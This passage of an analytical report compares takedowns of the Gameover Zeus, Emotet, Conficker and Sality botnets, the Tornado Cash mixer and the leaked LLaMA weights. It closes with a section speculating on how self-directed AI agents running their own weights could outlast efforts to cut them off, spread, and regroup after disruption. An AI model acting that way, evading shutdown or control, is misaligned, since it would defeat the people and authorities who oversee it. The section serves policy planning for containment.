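Criminals used Gameover Zeus to steal banking passwords from infected computers, then used the passwords to send victims' money abroad. By 2014 the software had infected between 500,000 and 1 million machines and caused more than $100 million in losses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. The infected machines relayed commands to one another, so there was no central server to seize.

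In late May 2014 the FBI, police in eleven other countries and several security companies acted together against Gameover Zeus, a network of infected computers. A federal court in Pittsburgh let them redirect the computers' requests for instructions to substitute servers. The court also let the FBI record the internet addresses of the computers that made contact, so that internet providers could help the owners remove the malware.

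About six weeks later, the U.S. Department of Justice reported in *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* that all or nearly all the active machines were contacting only the substitute server. The number of infected machines had fallen by 31 per cent, so the criminals had lost control of the network while more than two-thirds of the machines were still infected. The same operation disabled Cryptolocker, which encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom. Cryptolocker could not encrypt files on newly infected computers without reaching its operators' servers.

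Criminals released new versions of Gameover that July. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that they had to build a new botnet because the original was still locked down. Researchers at the security company Bitdefender counted 5,907 internet addresses for one new version and 4,316 for another, according to Computerworld New Zealand. The two counts add up to 1 or 2 per cent of the original botnet, though such counts are rough because some computers get a new address every time they connect. American prosecutors charged the alleged administrator, Evgeniy Bogachev, and the government later offered up to $3 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. He was probably in Russia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reward Announced for Cyber Fugitive*.

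Emotet recovered much better from a takedown that looked more thorough. Its operators hired it out to other criminals, who used it to install ransomware and other malware. Nextgov's *Justice Notches Major Win with Global Botnet Takedown* (2021) reports 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. That January, authorities in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took control of its infrastructure, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). On 25 April they used that control to uninstall Emotet from the infected machines.

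*Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) dates the first signs of the Emotet botnet's comeback to 15 November 2021, less than ten months after the takedown. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* calls this surprising because the police had in effect wiped out the botnet. But they had not caught everyone who could rebuild it. Another botnet, TrickBot, also helped Emotet return by installing it on machines that TrickBot already controlled.

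John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, had told CyberScoop in January that success often depends on arresting the main people and holding them for a long time. Emotet's return fits that view. Gameover fits it less well, because Bogachev also stayed free, yet the new versions of the botnet were tiny that summer. Two cases are too few to show why one botnet recovered and the other did not.

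### Infections that outlast the operator's control

Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, spread between Windows computers on its own. A group of companies and researchers led by Microsoft worked with ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, and with registries around the world to block the web addresses where infected machines would look for orders. About 6.5 million machines were infected when the group cut off those orders, according to Dark Reading (2012).

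The US Department of Homeland Security financed a review of the working group's results, The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). According to SecurityWeek's summary, the working group's greatest achievement was stopping the botnet's author from using it to do wider damage. Its greatest failure was that it could not fully clean the infected machines, although the review said this might have been an unrealistic goal. The working group also did not identify the author, which iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* lists as a key failure.

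Conficker was still on 1.7 million machines at the end of 2011 and on about 1 million in 2015, according to CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*. The figures come from different methods, so the rate of decline is uncertain. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Dutch researchers found no visible effect. An infected computer usually still worked, and its owner often did not know it was infected.

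The even older Sality botnet had been spreading since 2003 when authorities cut off its operator on 31 August 2026. At its peak, it gave the operator access to as many as 1 million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). Investigators linked more than 11 million internet addresses to it over the years, so address counts can far exceed the number of machines infected at any one time.

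Like Gameover, Sality had no central server. Authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania seized the domains that held its malicious files, while the security company CrowdStrike redirected the infected machines to servers the defenders controlled. Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* (2026) reports that this cut the operator off from every machine still under their control. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, is working with internet providers to notify the owners of the infected machines.

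The operation is good evidence that authorities can disable a botnet that has no centre, but weaker evidence that they can do so quickly. Europol had supported work against Sality since 2017, and by August 2026 the botnet was down to just over 15,000 machines, less than 2 per cent of its peak.

Police sometimes have to act against the same software twice. An operation in June 2026 targeted StealC, a program that steals passwords. Five months later, authorities took down another 102 of its servers, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026).

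### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users pay a fixed amount into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, so outsiders can't easily match withdrawals to deposits. The pools are smart contracts, which are programs that run on the thousands of computers in the Ethereum network. Unlike botnet operators, who want to stay in control, the developers of Tornado Cash permanently gave up their power to change the main pools in 2020.

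The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. According to Unlock Blockchain, it accused the service of facilitating more than $7 billion in illicit transactions, including some for North Korean hackers. This figure is probably much too high, because the service had handled only about $7 billion in total. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, linked at least $1.5 billion of that to crime.

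US Treasury sanctions barred Americans from dealing with any property of Tornado Cash, which the Treasury thought included the smart contracts, according to an analysis on Mondaq. Tornado Cash's website went offline, and the code-sharing site GitHub temporarily removed the project's code. But the contracts had no bank account or supplier that authorities could cut off, and anyone with the right software could still use them.

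Use of Tornado Cash fell sharply and then partly recovered. Chainalysis found that the money flowing in dropped by 68 per cent in the 30 days after the listing. In the first half of 2024, deposits reached about $1.9 billion, around 50 per cent more than in the whole of 2023, according to the data firm Flipside. Elliptic reported in March 2024 that North Korean hackers had gone back to Tornado Cash after authorities seized the mixer they had moved to, Sinbad, which had servers that police could take.

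The listing probably still made it harder for criminals to hide, because a mixer conceals its users in a crowd and many lawful users had left. But it could not close the service. In late 2022 most new blocks, the batches in which Ethereum records transactions, came through intermediaries that left out Tornado Cash. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if 80 per cent of blocks exclude a transaction, the user waits about a minute on average. The transaction needed only one willing participant among thousands, which the software found automatically.

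Six users of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash sued the Treasury over its sanctions on the service, and a federal appeals court ruled for them on 26 November 2024 (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). Sanctions law lets the Treasury block property, and the judges held that unchangeable smart contracts are not property. According to the law firm BCLP, they reasoned that nobody can control the contracts or exclude anyone else from using them. The judges left it to Congress to close the gap in the law. BCLP adds that the ruling probably would not protect services whose operators keep some control. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

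Prosecutors did better against the developers of Tornado Cash. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison for laundering $1.2 billion. American prosecutors charged two other developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in 2023. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to break sanctions. Prosecutors have asked to retry him on those two charges, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*.

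Prosecutors accuse Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, of knowingly helping criminals hide more than $1 billion. Storm replies in CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm* that he faces prison "for a protocol I don't control". He has a point about the contracts, but the developers also ran a website and other tools that made the contracts easy to use, and they could have changed those. Courts have had less trouble with Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that one man, Roman Sterlingov, ran. An appeals court upheld his conviction, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

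Convicting Storm may deter other developers from writing such a service, but it can't stop Tornado Cash, which would keep running even if all three of its developers were in prison.

### The LLaMA weights

After the LLaMA weights leaked in March 2023, Meta tried to have copies taken down. The first link had appeared on the message board 4chan, and users quickly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. In one of its takedown requests, quoted by Vice, Meta described a GitHub copy as an unauthorised distribution that infringed copyright or amounted to improper use. GitHub took that copy offline.

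The requests worked only against websites run by companies. CyberScoop reported that anyone could still easily download the model by torrent, in which people who already have a file send pieces of it to others. The smallest of the model's four versions had 7 billion parameters, which would take up only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Within about two weeks of the leak, hobbyists were running that version on laptops. That July, Meta published the weights of the model's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

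No police force tried to recover LLaMA, and few people thought it dangerous, so the case shows only what a company can achieve with copyright notices. But police would have had to deal with people who wanted to keep their copies. They rarely have this problem with botnets, since owners of computers infected with Gameover wanted the malware gone as soon as they knew about it.

### What decided the outcome

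| Case | Who directed it | People to arrest | Source of money | What happened to the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameover Zeus | Operators, through the infected machines | Alleged leader charged but not caught | Stolen bank transfers | Down 31% in six weeks |
| Emotet | Operators, through their own servers | Some remained free | Hire fees from other criminals | Police deleted them, but new ones appeared within ten months |
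| Conficker | An unknown author, until defenders blocked the addresses | Author never identified | Barely used | About 1 million left in 2015 |
| Sality | One operator, through the infected machines | No arrest announced by early September 2026 | Stolen cryptocurrency | Over 15,000 at the takedown, with cleaning under way |
| Tornado Cash | Nobody | Three developers charged | Users' own funds | The contracts still run |
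| LLaMA weights | Nobody | An anonymous leaker | None needed | Users kept them |

Central direction made the biggest difference to whether authorities could stop the software. The machines in all four botnets needed orders to do most of their damage, so authorities could disable the botnets by blocking those orders, without cleaning every machine. This worked even for Conficker, whose author they never found. Tornado Cash and LLaMA didn't depend on such orders, so authorities couldn't stop them this way.

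Arrests and seizures of money affect what happens after a takedown more than seizures of servers do. Emotet's operators moved $10.5 million through a single cryptocurrency platform in two years and spent almost $500,000 on their infrastructure, according to a British police analysis in Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021). They could easily have afforded to replace the seized servers. In 2023 the authorities who took down another botnet, Qakbot, also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Losing that money hurts a gang more than losing servers, though it was far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars in damage Qakbot had caused.

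### How an AI agent might differ

An agent that uses a hosted model resembles a botnet with a central server, because it stops when the developer closes its account. An agent with its own copy of the weights may not need anyone's orders, because it can work out the next step itself from a goal in its written instructions. After defenders cut off Conficker's author, infected machines could do little except spread the worm, but cutting off whoever started such an agent might change very little.

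This is conjecture, since no police force has yet had to take down a network of such agents. The closest evidence is OpenAI's test in July 2026, when agents had a new message board within about a day of losing the old one. But those agents ran on OpenAI's own computers and did not have to find or keep hardware.

In March 2026 American authorities seized domains and servers behind four botnets, including Kimwolf, the network of hijacked devices in Anthropic's estimate, while police in Canada and Germany targeted the operators. The four had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly ones such as web cameras and routers, according to Alaska Native News' *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets for attacks targeting victims worldwide* (2026). The seizures could stop the operators from ordering further attacks. If the devices had been running AI agents that needed no orders, someone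 would have had to clean or unplug them, which could take many years, judging by Conficker.

AI agents might also be easier to find than ordinary malware. Conficker was small enough for owners to overlook, but even a small AI model takes up gigabytes and uses much of a good graphics card's capacity. An owner whose computer became too slow for games would have a reason to look for the cause. This too is a guess, and it becomes less reassuring as smaller models improve.

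Money would limit agents on rented hardware more than it limited Emotet. Emotet's operators spent about $250,000 a year on infrastructure, slightly less than the assumed rent for one server that can run a trillion-parameter model. They could have rented about 18 such servers with the income they moved through that one platform. A successful criminal group could therefore afford to run a large model, but it would have to make many more payments that investigators could trace.

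The Tornado Cash ruling is probably less of an obstacle to controlling AI agents than it looks, because a smart contract runs on the whole Ethereum network, whereas a copy of an AI model runs on particular machines. Even if nobody owns the agent, somebody owns each machine, and a court can give its owner orders once the authorities have found the machine.

The most serious difference between botnets and AI agents could be how much time authorities have to prepare. Before the action against Sality, the partners had held weekly calls for weeks, after years of earlier work. They had time for this because the botnet has existed since 2003. A group of AI agents that doubled every three days, as in the earlier example, would not leave enough time. Police, cloud companies and internet providers would do better to agree on contacts and draft the court applications before they have a case.
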